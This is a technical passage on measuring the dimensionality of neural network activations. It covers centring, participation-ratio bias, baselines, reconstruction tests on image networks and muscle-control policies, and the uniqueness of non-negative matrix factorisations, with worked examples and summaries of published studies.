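In a layer of ten independent units, each with mean activation 10 and variance 1, the average squared activation is 10² + 1 = 101 per unit and 1,010 in total. A component with equal weight on every unit captures all 1,000 that comes from the means and 1 of the 10 that comes from the variance, the part in which all the activations rise or fall together. The uncentred VAF1 is therefore 1,001/1,010, or 99.1%. After centring, the same component explains 10% of the variance, as does each of the other nine. The participation ratio is 1.02 without centring and 10 with it. The uncentred component mostly reflects the units' average activity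 and captures little of how the layer's activations differ between inputs.

If *s* is the share of the squared activity that comes from the means, the share of variance that a factorisation explains is

1 − (1 − VAF) / (1 − s)

In the example, *s* is 99.0%, so a VAF of 99.1% becomes 10%. With this formula, a researcher can keep the non-negative components and still report how well they reproduce differences between inputs.

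VAF1 can never be lower than *s*, because a component made of the unit means, held constant across inputs, already achieves that value. The effect is smaller but still substantial in layers of rectified units. If the weighted sums entering these units are independent and normally distributed around zero, the means account for 1/π, or about 32%, of the squared activity, so VAF1 would be at least that high even in a layer of hundreds of unrelated units.

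Centring can also reduce the number of components needed. The matrix [[2, 1], [1, 2]] takes two components to rebuild exactly. Both columns have a mean of 1.5, and subtracting it leaves (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5), which are multiples of each other, so the centred matrix needs only one component.

Activations can also be centred in two ways. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, recommend subtracting each unit's mean across inputs to study how a layer represents those inputs. Subtracting each input's mean across units works for studying how the units vary together. The two methods generally give different participation ratios. In the ten-unit example, subtracting each input's mean across units removes the shared level of 10 and one direction of fluctuation, leaving nine dimensions instead of ten.

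### Too few inputs or units

A matrix with 20 rows can't have a rank above 20, however rich the network's activity is. The participation ratio has the same problem in a less obvious form. Chun and colleagues show that, for *n* inputs and *m* recorded units, the measured value follows

1/PR(measured) ≈ 1/n + 1/m + 1/PR(true)

Here the true value is the one we would get with unlimited inputs and units. The approximation assumes that all three numbers are large and that overall activity is similar across inputs and across units.

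The bias comes from comparing inputs with themselves. If every input produces the same total activity, the participation ratio equals one divided by the average squared similarity between pairs of inputs, where an input's similarity to itself is 1. Suppose the true dimension is 50, so the average squared similarity between different inputs is 1/50, or 0.02. With 100 inputs, 1% of all pairs consist of an input and itself. These pairs raise the overall average to 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.02 = 0.0298, which lowers the measured dimension to about 34. Pairing each unit with itself has a similar effect.

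This bias makes comparisons between studies risky. If every relevant unit were recorded, a layer with a true dimension of 50 would have a measured dimension of about 40 on 200 inputs and 49 on 2,000. Small samples also shrink the measured differences between layers. On 50 inputs, layers with true dimensions of 50 and 500 would have measured dimensions of about 25 and 45.

Chun and colleagues correct the bias by leaving out the self-comparisons, so that the numerator and denominator of the participation ratio are averaged only over different inputs and different units. With centring, some of the sums involve four inputs at once, so the method needs at least four inputs. The numerator and denominator are then unbiased, but their ratio still has a small bias. Computing time grows with matrix size at the same rate as for the ordinary calculation.

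On simulated data with a true dimension of 50 and some added noise, the corrected estimate stayed close to 50 across a wide range of sample sizes, with a slight bias when there were very few inputs or units. For 200 inputs and 100 units, which is within this range, the formula above gives an uncorrected value of about 29 before noise is added. Chun and colleagues also used four sets of brain recordings, from mice, macaques and people. Nobody knows the true dimension of these data, so they checked how much the estimate changed when they discarded part of each set. The corrected estimate changed least, which shows that it is stable but is weaker evidence than recovering a known answer.

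Their test on an artificial network used Llama 3, a language model with 4,096 numbers per layer at each position. They used 483 sentences in each of nine languages and kept only the activations at the last token of each sentence. Every unit was available, so only the limited number of inputs could distort the estimate. With a tenth of the sentences, about 48 per language, the uncorrected participation ratio could not exceed 47, and it fell well below the corrected estimate. It still showed correctly that the dimension rises towards the middle layers and then falls, although it missed some finer differences between layers. Uncorrected values can therefore be good enough for comparing layers on the same inputs.

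The correction assumes that the inputs are independent random draws. Many activation matrices violate this assumption because their rows come from neighbouring positions in one image or successive tokens in one text. A thousand tokens from ten documents may contain much less variety than a thousand tokens from a thousand documents. Chun and colleagues provide a weighted version of the correction for samples that over-represent some kinds of input, but the researcher has to know the correct proportions.

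Independent noise in each unit spreads variance over every direction, which raises the count, whereas a small sample lowers it. For brain recordings, Chun and colleagues suggest presenting each input twice and multiplying activity from one presentation by activity from the other. This averages out independent noise, but not slow drifts that affect both presentations. Most artificial networks don't need this step because they give identical activations each time they process an input.

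VAF thresholds are also unreliable when there are few inputs, because using as many components as inputs always gives a perfect fit. A simple check is to fit the components on some inputs, then calculate VAF on others with H held fixed.

### Baselines for a component count

A VAF1 of 60% or a participation ratio of 12 means little without a value to compare it with. One useful comparison comes from shuffling the entries within each column of A, independently of the other columns. This preserves each unit's mean, variance and range of activations but removes the relations between units. If the original matrix needs far fewer components than the shuffled versions, the units vary together.

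Shuffling would expose the problem in the ten-unit example. Those units were already independent, so the shuffled matrix would also have a VAF1 of about 99.1%. A shuffled matrix also has the same number of rows and columns as the original, so its count reflects the same limits on sample size. Statisticians choose the number of components with a related procedure, parallel analysis, which keeps a component only if it explains more variance than the corresponding component of random data.

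Comparing a trained network with an untrained one that has the same architecture and receives the same inputs can show whether training produced the low dimension, which shuffled activations can't. Janik and Witaszczyk measured the entropy dimension of ResNet-56, an image classifier, before training and at intervals over 100 passes through the data. They treated each image position as a separate row, as NMF studies of such networks usually do. In the final block of layers, which has 64 units per layer, the dimension rose during training on all four tasks whose training curves they plotted. A low dimension in a network like this would therefore not be evidence of what it had learned, because the dimension was lower before training.

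One of the tasks was to memorise images with random labels. Three of five networks reached at least 93% accuracy on the training images, while the other two reached 24% and 34%. The two that failed had much lower dimensions in the final block. Five networks are too few for a firm conclusion, but the pattern fits the comparison with untrained networks.

Lower dimension can also accompany better performance. Ratzon and Barak trained networks to look at a handwritten digit, add a given number to it and draw the result. When training included larger additions, the networks' activity had a lower participation ratio and they did better on combinations they had never seen, although results varied widely between networks. Whether dimension should rise or fall therefore depends on the task.

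The number of components can also fall and then rise within a single training run. *MyoDex* (Caggiano, Dasari and Kumar, 2023) trained a network to control the 39 muscles of a simulated hand and used VAF to count muscle synergies, which are groups of muscles that act together. These synergies are components of the network's output rather than of a hidden layer. After 2,500 training iterations, it took more than 12 synergies to reproduce the muscle activity well. The number needed was lowest at around 12,500 iterations and higher again at 37,500.

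The early and late versions both needed more synergies but behaved very differently. When trained further on individual tasks, the version from 2,500 iterations could learn 56 of 57 tasks, though slowly. The version from 37,500 iterations learned some tasks almost immediately but only 35 in total. Caggiano and colleagues suggest that the late synergies had become specialised for particular tasks. The number of synergies alone would not distinguish this specialisation from the early network's lack of organisation.

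For some tasks, researchers can calculate the expected number of components from the training data. Aitken and colleagues tabulated how often each word appeared in each class and calculated how many dimensions they needed to describe those counts. For reviews rated from one to five stars, they needed two, roughly corresponding to how positive a word is and how strong it is. Five unrelated classes would have needed four. Networks trained on such reviews also used mainly two dimensions, which held more than 98% of the variance in their states. A researcher who expected four dimensions and had not analyzed the word counts might have concluded that the network had lost half of the distinctions it needed.

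Aitken and colleagues also found that a strong training penalty on large weights (regularisation) lowered the dimension, while a weak one could raise it. A fair baseline should therefore use the same training settings, as well as the same task, as the network being measured.

### Flat and curved activity

All the indices so far measure linear dimension, the number of straight directions needed to contain the activity. Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to specify a position on the surface where the activity lies. The two are equal if the surface is flat, but a curved surface can have a much higher linear dimension than intrinsic dimension.

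Driscoll and colleagues' networks held a remembered direction on a ring of stable states. A single angle θ specifies a position on a ring, so the ring's intrinsic dimension is 1. A circle's linear dimension is 2, because it needs two axes, cos θ and sin θ. The linear dimension can be higher when more units encode the same angle. If six units compute cos θ, sin θ, cos 2θ, sin 2θ, cos 3θ and sin 3θ, and all angles are equally common, their activations are uncorrelated and have equal variances. The participation ratio is then 6, although the network still represents only one angle. NMF and PCA both build activity by adding fixed patterns together, so their counts follow the linear dimension.

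Estimates of intrinsic dimension use small neighbourhoods, where a curved surface is nearly flat. Aitken and colleagues tried three. The first, the local participation ratio, applies PCA to a point and its nearest neighbours and averages the results over several such points. The second uses the distances to successive neighbours. The third, the correlation dimension, counts the pairs of points that lie within a distance *r* of each other. Doubling *r* roughly doubles this count on a curve and quadruples it on a surface, so its growth rate gives the dimension. These methods matched the predicted dimension of the text classifiers less well than the linear measures did, which makes sense because the predicted shapes are flat.

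Local estimates are also sensitive to noise. Even slight noise scatters points in every direction, and at a small enough scale this scatter can be larger than the movement along the surface. In a simulation with a known intrinsic dimension, Chun and colleagues found that TwoNN, a popular method based on each point's two nearest neighbours, greatly overestimated the dimension when they added noise. A local version of the ordinary participation ratio underestimated it because each neighbourhood contained few points. Their corrected version of the local ratio recovered the true value at the smallest neighbourhoods it could use. On recordings from a macaque's visual cortex, the corrected version gave a much lower dimension than TwoNN.

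## Whether the components that explain variance also drive the output

Measures of variance depend only on the activation matrix, so they cannot show whether the components leave out something that the next layer needs. A reconstruction test replaces the layer's activations with a version rebuilt from the components and measures how well the network still performs. Salfati used this kind of test to find the damage in GPT-2, and Bağcı and colleagues used it to find the drop in accuracy with semi-NMF.

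### How the test works

The test has five steps:

1. Run the network on a set of inputs and record the activation matrix A for one layer.
2. Factorise A with *k* components, using NMF, PCA or another method, and compute the reconstruction. With PCA, this includes adding the units' means back.
3. Run the network on the same inputs again, but replace the layer's activations with the matching rows of the reconstruction. The later layers keep their weights and compute as usual.
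4. Measure the output, for example by classification accuracy, and compare it with the original.
5. Repeat with other values of *k* to get a curve of performance against the number of components.

The component count is the smallest *k* that keeps performance above a chosen level, such as 95% of the original. That level is also a threshold, but it is based on how well the network does its task.

The matrix [[2, 1], [1, 2]] from the worked example shows how the test and VAF can give different results. The best single component gives a reconstruction of 1.5 everywhere and a VAF of 90%. Suppose a unit in the next layer adds the two activations. It receives 3 on both inputs, before and after the replacement, so the missing 10% makes no difference. If the unit instead subtracts the second activation from the first, it receives 1 on one input and −1 on the other before the replacement, but 0 on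 both afterwards, so its output no longer differs between the inputs.

In a layer of any size, the reconstruction leaves an error E = A − WH. If V is the matrix of weights leading into the next layer, the input to that layer changes by EV. VAF depends only on the size of E, while the output depends on EV and on what the later layers do with it. Large errors can cancel out when the next layer combines the units, and small ones can grow if the weights are large.

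Success is easier to interpret than failure. If replacing the activations with their reconstruction from the *k* components preserves the output, those components contain all the information the later layers need, at least for the inputs tested. If the output gets worse, the components may have left out necessary information, or the later layers may respond badly only because the reconstructed activity is unlike any that occurred in training.

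### Rectified units and non-negative rank

The test with NMF comes from Collins, Bigdeli and Süsstrunk (2018), in *Detecting Memorization in ReLU Networks*. They examined how a network's rectified units switch on and off to investigate whether it had learned general patterns or memorised its training examples.

A rectified unit is on when its weighted sum is positive and off otherwise. If every input in a batch switches on the same units, the layer is linear on that batch, because deleting the units that are off and removing the rectifiers from the rest would give the same activations. The more the on/off pattern varies between inputs, the further the layer is from linear.

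Collins and colleagues describe this variety by imagining switches in the layer. Each switch turns on a fixed group of units for a fixed group of inputs, and a unit is on if at least one switch turns it on. One switch is enough when all the inputs share a pattern, but in the most complicated case every unit needs its own switch.

Non-negative numbers can't cancel out, so in an exact NMF, a unit's activation is positive whenever at least one component has both a positive amount for that input and a positive entry for that unit. Each component therefore works like a switch that turns on a set of units. The non-negative rank, the smallest number of components in any exact NMF, can't be lower than the number of switches needed to reproduce which units are active on which inputs.

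This can make the non-negative rank higher than the ordinary rank. For example, take four units that respond to four inputs as follows:

A = [[1, 1, 0, 0], [0, 1, 1, 0], [0, 0, 1, 1], [1, 0, 0, 1]]

The rank is 3, because the fourth row equals the first minus the second plus the third. The non-negative rank is 4, because the matrix has eight positive entries and a non-negative component can cover at most two of them without adding activity where the matrix has a zero. Methods that allow negative numbers need only three components, because they can create those zeros by cancellation.

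Finding the exact non-negative rank of a large matrix is intractable in general. The exact rank would also be misleading, since even a tiny stray activation counts as a unit being on. Collins and colleagues therefore fitted approximate NMFs with increasing *k* and used the network's accuracy to judge how good the approximation had to be.

### Networks that memorised their training labels

Collins and colleagues created networks that had memorised to different degrees by randomising labels in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The proportion of training images with random labels ranged from none to all across six levels, and they trained ten networks at each level. A random label is unrelated to what is in the picture, so a network can only learn it by memorising the image. All of the networks were large enough to reach perfect accuracy on their training images, so training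 accuracy could not show which of them had memorised.

The reconstruction test used batches of 50 images from a single class. If a network has learned what the images in a class have in common, its later layers should respond to them similarly, so a few components should be enough. A network that has memorised the images has to represent them separately and should therefore need more components.

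As predicted, compressing the deep layers reduced accuracy more when more of the training labels had been random, so networks that had memorised needed more components. This agrees with Janik and Witaszczyk's small experiment, in which networks that memorised random labels had higher-dimensional activity than those that failed to. The networks that had not memorised had the lower count in both experiments, but they were the better networks only in Collins and colleagues' experiment.

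Collins and colleagues repeated the test one layer at a time and summarised each curve of accuracy against *k* by the area under it, which is large when few components are enough for high accuracy. Except for those trained entirely on random labels, the networks behaved similarly in the early layers. They diverged in the later layers, then became more alike again in the last convolutional layer, where every network has to group images that share a label. In the networks trained only on random labels, this process seemed to happen earlier. A test on a single layer could therefore have ranked the networks wrongly.

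Collins and colleagues also compared NMF with PCA and with random ablation, which sets randomly chosen units to zero. This time they compressed the last three convolutional layers together. With PCA, all the networks regained good accuracy with few components, so it barely separated the networks that had memorised from those that had not. Random ablation separated them better than PCA did, but less well than NMF. PCA compresses better than NMF because it can rebuild complicated on-off patterns from few components by letting them cancel, as in the four-by-four matrix. This may be why it separated the networks so poorly.

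The approach also worked on 96 networks that Collins and colleagues trained with the correct labels, using different batch sizes, optimisers and penalties on large weights. The area under the NMF curve had a correlation of −0.82 with generalisation error, so networks that needed few components tended to do better on new images. The correlation for random ablation was −0.61. The paper prints −.064 for PCA, but it ranks PCA ahead of random ablation, so this is probably a misprint for −0.64. In three training runs, the NMF area also peaked close to the point where test error was lowest. This suggests that it could help decide when to stop training, although three smoothed curves are not much evidence.

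The counts from single-class batches do not show how many components a network needs to tell classes apart. Collins and colleagues tested VGG-19, an image classifier, on 50 classes from the ImageNet photograph collection. On single-class batches, compressing its three deepest convolutional layers to a few components raised accuracy above that of the unmodified network. They attribute this to the removal of noise. It may also happen because components taken from images of only one class pull every reconstruction towards what that class has in common, which makes the class easier to recognise. On batches of mixed classes, accuracy returned to its original level only when *k* was large.

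### Restricting a policy's muscle commands

The same kind of test can be applied to a network's output signals when they control a body. *MyoChallenge 2025* (Wang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which teams trained networks to control the muscles of simulated bodies. In the football event, a body with legs and a trunk but no arms had to walk up to a ball and score a penalty. Only one team scored in the final phase. Its policy (the network that chooses actions) received the state of the body at each time step and sent a command to each of 290 muscles.

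The team recorded the commands from 1,000 attempts and applied PCA to them, with time steps as rows and muscles as columns. They report 292 columns, two more than the number of muscles, and don't explain the difference. The first 50 components explained 95.03% of the variance, so the policy would have about 50 dimensions by the usual variance threshold.

The team then ran a test called control subspace inactivation. At every time step, they projected the policy's commands onto a chosen set of components before the commands reached the muscles, which removed any activity outside those components. The policy needed at least 120 components to reach 95% of its normal performance. Components 51 to 120 therefore affected performance, even though all the components after the fiftieth together explained less than 5% of the variance.

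One likely reason for the large gap is that errors in this test can build up. When a foot lands slightly wrong, the body starts the next step from a worse position, and the policy has to respond with commands that are again incomplete. An image classifier's small error on one picture doesn't affect the next.

Wang and colleagues suggest that low-dimensional muscle activity results from good control and is not required for it. The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, that counting components by variance underestimated how many this policy used. The policy scored on only 32% of its penalties in the final phase, with a slow approach and a small kick, and a more skilful policy might use a different number of components.

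In *Arnold*, An, Chiappa and colleagues (2025) ran the test on more tasks. Arnold is a single policy that controls four simulated body models in 14 tasks, such as reaching with a finger, turning a pen and walking to a target. They tested the 11 tasks that use a 39-muscle hand. They tried PCA and NMF with every number of components from 1 to 39, and ran 100 attempts per task. They measured performance as the share of time the policy met its target, relative to an expert policy trained only on that task.

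Explained variance again underestimated the number of components needed, and PCA and NMF led to similar conclusions. An and colleagues needed relatively few components when they fitted them to one task at a time, especially for reaching, but substantially more when they fitted one set to all 11 tasks. The subspaces differed much more between tasks than between different policies performing the same task, and smaller networks showed the same pattern. A count from a single task is therefore a poor guide to how many components a policy needs across all its tasks.

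### Retraining within the restricted subspace

A policy might fail the projection test because the restricted commands are insufficient for the task, or because it was never trained with them. The projection changes how the body moves, which can put it in positions that were rare in training.

An and colleagues investigated this by letting policies practise under the restriction. Retraining Arnold would have taken too much computing time, so they trained a small network for each task, then limited its commands to a low-dimensional subspace that could change during further training. Each network trained for another 5 million steps, by either imitation or reinforcement learning. With imitation, it practised in the positions it reached under the restriction but still tried to copy an expert's commands. With reinforcement learning, it was rewarded for success and could find a new way of moving.

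Imitation training left the results mostly unchanged, so unfamiliar positions probably explain little of the lost performance. After reinforcement learning, the networks performed well with fewer dimensions than the original test had suggested they needed on the elbow and finger tasks, and on two tasks that involve rotating a pair of balls in the palm. On the hardest tasks, including walking and moving objects, further training made performance worse. An and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of training on those tasks, since it would be strange for a network to need more dimensions after practice than before.

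These results distinguish the number of components that an existing policy uses from the smallest number with which any policy could do the task. An and colleagues treat the result of the projection test as an upper bound, which retraining can lower. The penalty-taking policy needed 120 components to keep its performance, but its analysis did not include retraining, and a policy that had learned within a smaller subspace might have scored just as often.

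### Small components that correct errors

Hawes and Nolan (2026), in *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks*, worked out what some low-variance activity does. They trained recurrent networks to move along a simulated track, stop in a reward zone and continue to the end. At each step the network chose to stop or go, and a random draw set its speed if it went. A signal marked the reward zone on half of the trials. On the uncued half, the network could find the zone only by adding up how far it had moved.

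Most of the analysis concerns one network with 512 recurrent units. Hawes and Nolan applied PCA to its activity and then held chosen components at their averages while the network performed the task. The altered activity affected the current action and carried over into the next time step. The recurrent weights determine how the units influence one another from one step to the next. Hawes and Nolan also used SVD to split these weights into 512 rank-one pieces, called modes, and rebuilt the network from the strongest ones. These modes describe connections, so they are not components of the activation matrix.

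| What the network kept | Result |
|---|---|
| First 4 principal components of activity | Tracked location, but earned fewer rewards |
| First 15 principal components | Over 99% of rewards at familiar speeds |
| More than 35 principal components | Over 99% of rewards at new speeds |
| 5 strongest modes of the weights | Over 75% of rewards at familiar speeds |
| 224 or more modes | Over 99% of rewards at familiar speeds |

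The principal components ranked differently by variance than by importance. The sixth explained 4.1% of the variance, but fixing it at its average value cut performance on uncued trials by 93%. The third explained more variance by definition, but it mattered only when the network moved at speeds outside its training range, so a test at familiar speeds would have suggested that the network didn't need it.

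Hawes and Nolan checked whether these interventions had pushed the network into an abnormal state. When they held the sixth component fixed, the overall course of activity and the units' firing rates stayed within their normal ranges. By contrast, multiplying all the recurrent weights by 1.1 drove the activity far outside its usual range and cut rewards to 12.8%. These results make it more likely that the sixth component carries something needed for the task.

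To find out what the weaker modes contribute, Hawes and Nolan changed the network's speed for a single time step. Activity in the two strongest modes, which track location, then overshot or undershot the correct value. The full network corrected the error on the next step. A network cut down to those two modes before the correction failed to do so, and it needed more than 224 modes to match the full network. The two strongest modes therefore estimate location, and the many weaker ones, which Hawes and Nolan call a scaffold, keep that estimate accurate.

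Removing connections between modes confirmed this. Rewards on uncued trials quickly fell to zero when either of the two strongest modes lost its inputs from weaker modes. When the inputs to weaker modes were removed instead, the network still earned over 99% of its rewards. It makes sense for the weaker modes' corrections to have low variance, because the network corrects errors immediately, before they add up and become large.

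The required number of modes also depended on what Hawes and Nolan measured. In a two-dimensional maze, 64 modes were enough for a rebuilt network to earn as many rewards as the full one. But its internal estimate of location was noticeably worse and its routes were less efficient, and both kept improving as more modes were restored.

Holding activity components fixed had similar effects across 92 trained networks with different architectures and starting weights, so the effects were not limited to the main example. The division into core and scaffold may still be specific to tasks where errors accumulate. Hawes and Nolan note that in earlier research, low-rank connections seemed sufficient for simpler tasks such as sorting inputs into categories.

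### Why equally important features get unequal variance

Error correction cannot be the whole explanation, because a component's share of the variance can also fail to match its importance to the output in networks with no dynamics over time. In Lampinen and colleagues' simple network, the easy feature explains over 50% of the variance and the hard one about 5%, although both have the same role in the output.

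*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* uses lists of 32 zeros and ones as inputs. The easy feature is the value of one entry, and the hard feature is whether the sum of four others is odd. A linear regression from each feature to the layer's activations gives the share of the variance that the feature explains.

To test whether each feature's direction affected the output, the researchers subtracted the average activity when the feature was absent from the average activity when it was present. They then added or subtracted multiples of this difference while the network processed new inputs. Moving the activity along the easy feature's direction could reverse the network's answer about that feature on every test input without changing any answer about the hard feature. Moving it along the hard feature's direction could reverse the answers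 about the hard feature without changing those about the easy one, except when the change was extremely large. The hard feature's direction therefore controlled its own output as completely as the easy feature's did, even though it explained only 5% of the variance, compared with 50% for the easy feature's.

Reversing the hard feature also took a much smaller change, because the hard feature explains less variance. For a yes-or-no feature, the distance between the two averages is proportional to the square root of the variance it explains, so a tenfold difference in variance puts the easy feature's averages about 3.2 times as far apart as the hard feature's. The output layer can make up for the shorter distance with larger weights, so the two distances need not become equal during training.

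The order of learning explains only part of the imbalance, since training on the hard feature first did not eliminate it. The network normally learned the easy feature almost at once, but that feature's variance kept growing long afterward, especially while performance on the hard feature was improving fastest.

The rest of the gap arises because a network can compute a nonlinear feature in several ways. To compute whether exactly one of two inputs is on, for example, it can check that at least one is on and that they are not both on, or it can check for each input being on without the other. These intermediate steps produce different patterns of activity, and much of their variance does not correspond to the final answer. The gap disappeared only when the researchers both counted all the variance related to the hard feature's four inputs and trained that feature first.

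The variance a feature takes up also depends on other factors that have equally little to do with how much the output depends on that feature. Features present in only 10% of the training examples took up less variance than equally difficult ones present in half. In transformers, the type of network behind most language models, features that the network had to report earlier in its output tended to take up more variance. Features with many possible answers, such as which noun is the subject of a sentence, also tended to take up more than features with only two, such as whether the noun is plural.

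The bias does not always favour the easy feature, which rules out a simple correction. In one experiment, image networks with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, represented an object's shape more strongly than its colour, although colour was easier to learn. Networks without these connections represented colour more strongly. In the simple network, a moderate amount of dropout combined with Adam, a common optimiser, gave the hard feature slightly more variance than the easy one by the end of training. PCA would rank the same features differently in these networks, even though each network had learned to output all of them.

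### When the largest components do matter

The components that explain the most variance often have a strong effect on the output, and removing them usually does serious damage to the network's performance.

Collins and colleagues showed that the output depends on the few directions that carry most of the activity by reversing their test. They removed the part of the activity that the leading NMF or PCA components could reproduce and passed on only the remainder. This did the most harm to the networks trained on correct labels, which had been the most robust when random units were switched off. In VGG-19, removing the NMF components sharply reduced accuracy, and did so even more on batches from a single class.

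Hawes and Nolan showed that the leading components of their network's activity could control where it stopped. They fixed the first two at the values that normally correspond to a particular place on the track, wherever the network actually was. If that place was far from the reward zone, the network never stopped. If that place was in or just before the zone, the network stopped all along the track. Even the signal that marked the zone could not fully override the fixed values. The two components clearly drove behaviour, but a network that kept only the first four still performed poorly, so a set of components can strongly influence the output without being sufficient for good performance.

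A few large components are more likely to suffice when the network learns to work with them from the start. In *SAR*, Berg, Caggiano and Kumar (2023) first trained policies on simple movements and extracted 20 components that captured over 80% of the variance in muscle activity. They then trained new policies that could use these components. For a pair of legs with 80 muscles, a policy that controlled only the 20 components learned to walk on stairs, hills and other terrain within about 4 million training steps. Policies that controlled every muscle separately learned nothing useful in that time.

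The result is compatible with the projection tests, even though 20 components is far fewer than the 120 that the penalty-taking policy needed. The body and task were different, and Berg and colleagues' policy could learn a way of walking that suited the available components, without losing activity it already depended on. An and colleagues saw the same advantage on some tasks, where reinforcement learning reduced the number of dimensions needed.

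More precise tasks may still need the activity that the components leave out. Berg and colleagues let the policy combine the 20 components with separate commands to all 39 muscles when a hand had to turn many different objects. The policy succeeded more than 70% of the time on a set of 100 objects, compared with less than 20% for the methods without components. The components made learning easier, and the separate commands allowed adjustments that the components could not produce.

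Large components are also a more reliable guide to what drives the output when the test conditions resemble those under which the activity was recorded. Fifteen components were enough for Hawes and Nolan's network at familiar speeds, but not at new ones. Large components are more reliable, too, when the things a network has to distinguish are about equally common and equally difficult. For Aitken and colleagues' artificial language, theory predicted equal variance in every direction, so there was no small but necessary component that a variance threshold would exclude.

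A researcher can also reduce the number of dimensions without using variance. In the table tennis event of the competition Wang and colleagues describe, the winning team's policy chose 32 target values for the joints, and a separate controller calculated commands for 273 muscles from them. The team based this reduction on the mechanics of the body, so they did not have to discard muscle activity just because it was small.

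## When one matrix has several factorisations

A factorisation algorithm returns one pair of tables, W and H, but other pairs may fit the activation matrix A just as well. If their components differ, a description of the network based on one run depends partly on the algorithm's starting values.

The problem comes down to one line of algebra, which Fu, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics*, use to introduce it. For any invertible *k*-by-*k* matrix Q,

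WH = (WQ)(Q⁻¹H)

because Q and Q⁻¹ cancel. The new components, Q⁻¹H, are weighted sums of the old ones, and the new amounts, WQ, compensate exactly. Some choices of Q only reorder the components or change their scale, which makes no difference to their interpretation. A factorisation is identifiable, or unique, if these harmless choices are the only ones available.

WH = (WQ)(Q⁻¹H) for every invertible Q, so without sign conditions the factorisation is never unique. NMF also requires that WQ and Q⁻¹H have no negative entries. How much this rules out depends on the zeros in W and H. If every entry of W and H is positive, any Q close enough to the identity matrix still works, because a small enough change can't make a positive entry negative.

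### Two answers for one small matrix

The matrix from the worked example, with two inputs and two units, has two obvious exact factorisations:

A = [[2, 1], [1, 2]] = A × I = I × A

Here I is the identity matrix, [[1, 0], [0, 1]]. If W = A and H = I, the components are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and each contains a single unit. If W = I and H = A, the components are (2, 1) and (1, 2), and each spans both units. The VAF is 100% either way. But from the same activations, a researcher with the first result would report two separate parts, while one with the second would report that the layer mixes everything together.

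There are infinitely many factorisations in between, because the patterns (1, *t*) and (*t*, 1) rebuild A exactly for every *t* from 0 to 1/2. The second unit's share of the total activity is 1/3 on the first input and 2/3 on the second. Adding two components in non-negative amounts always gives a share between theirs, so one component must have a share of at most 1/3 and the other a share of at least 2/3. The data don't determine where in those ranges the two shares lie.

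The matrix [[2, 0], [0, 2]] has only one non-negative factorisation into two components, up to order and scale. Its inputs have shares of 0 and 1, which are the extremes, so the components must be (1, 0) and (0, 1).

*Partial Identifiability for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Gillis and Rajkó, 2022) gives the general rule for a matrix of rank 2. An exact NMF with two components is unique if and only if each component includes a unit that the other does not, and each is used on some input where the other is not. Neither factorisation of [[2, 1], [1, 2]] meets both conditions, because the single-unit components are both used on every input and the mixed components both include every unit.

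The toy layer that counted strokes passes this test because unit 1 responds only to horizontal strokes and unit 3 only to vertical ones, and two of the drawings contain just one kind of stroke. NMF can therefore return only the two stroke patterns. The mixed version of the layer, whose units compute *h* + *v*, 2*h* + *v*, *h* + 2*v* and 3*h* + *v*, fails because every unit responds to both kinds of stroke. The patterns (1, 3, 0, 5) and (2, 1, 5, 0) also reproduce its activations exactly on the same four drawings. The first of these is the layer's response to two horizontal strokes minus its response to one vertical stroke, so no drawing could produce it.

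### Conditions that make the components unique

Gillis and Rajkó know of no condition that is both necessary and sufficient for a factorisation with more than two components to be unique, but several conditions settle particular cases. These conditions apply to exact factorisations, and most assume that *k* equals the rank of the matrix.

A nonnegative factorisation can be unique only if, for every pair of components, each has an active unit where the other is inactive, and each is used on an input where the other is not. If component 1 is active on every unit where component 2 is active, for example, we can subtract a little of component 2 from component 1 without creating negative entries, then use slightly more of component 2 wherever component 1 appears. This changes the components but keeps the fit perfect.

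Separability is much stronger, and it guarantees uniqueness if it holds for both tables. For activations, this means every component has at least one unit that no other component activates, and at least one input on which it is the only component in use. Wang and Yuan (2026), in *Identifiability of Nonnegative Tensor Decompositions via Positive Scattering*, derived a more general test for data with two or more dimensions, which reduces to the same requirement for an ordinary matrix.

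The sufficiently scattered condition is a relaxed version of separability. With three components, we can scale the amounts for each input so that they add up to one and plot the input as a point in a triangle, where each corner stands for using one component alone. Separability requires an input at every corner. The sufficiently scattered condition only requires the shape enclosed by the inputs to contain the circle that touches all three sides, along with a technical condition that usually holds when this one does. If the inputs are sufficiently scattered and the units satisfy the equivalent condition, the factorisation is unique.

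The inputs no longer need to be pure, but many must still lie on the edges of the triangle, where a component is absent. With *k* components, each must be absent from at least *k* − 1 inputs and have zero weight on at least *k* − 1 units. Checking the full condition is computationally intractable in general.

#### When only some components are unique

A factorisation can also contain some unique components and some arbitrary ones. Gillis and Rajkó prove that a component is unique if some input uses that component alone and the other components remain linearly independent when restricted to the units where that component is zero.

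One of their examples has three inputs and five units, with activations (2, 1, 1, 0, 0), (2, 3, 1, 2, 1) and (2, 1, 3, 2, 2). If these three vectors are the components, the first is unique. This is because it is zero on the last two units, where the other two are (2, 1) and (2, 2), which are not multiples of each other.

Without the fifth unit, the guarantee no longer holds. The components (1, 1, 0, 0), (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 2) then rebuild all three inputs, and the original first component is the sum of two of these. Recording one more unit can therefore determine whether a component counts as real or as a sum of smaller parts.

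These requirements are practical to check, unlike the sufficiently scattered condition, and Gillis and Rajkó provide an algorithm for checking them. A researcher could use it to report which components the data determine, at least when the factorisation is exact.

#### Choosing the smallest volume

Another approach adds a rule for choosing between the exact factorisations. Minimum-volume NMF picks the components that enclose the data most tightly. *On Identifiability of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Fu, Huang and Sidiropoulos, 2017) proves that one version of this rule gives a unique answer if the amounts are sufficiently scattered. The components only have to be linearly independent. They need no zeros and can contain negative numbers, so the result also covers semi-NMF.

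For [[2, 1], [1, 2]], the rule selects (2, 1) and (1, 2). If we scale each component's amounts to sum to one across the inputs, the squared volume is 9 for these components and 81 for the single-unit ones. This answer is unique only because the rule treats each input as a pure example of one component. If the network had two independent units and both inputs activated both of them, the rule would return the wrong components. A preference for components with as many zeros as possible would select (1, 0) and (0, 1), which would be wrong if the true components were (2, 1) and (1, 2).

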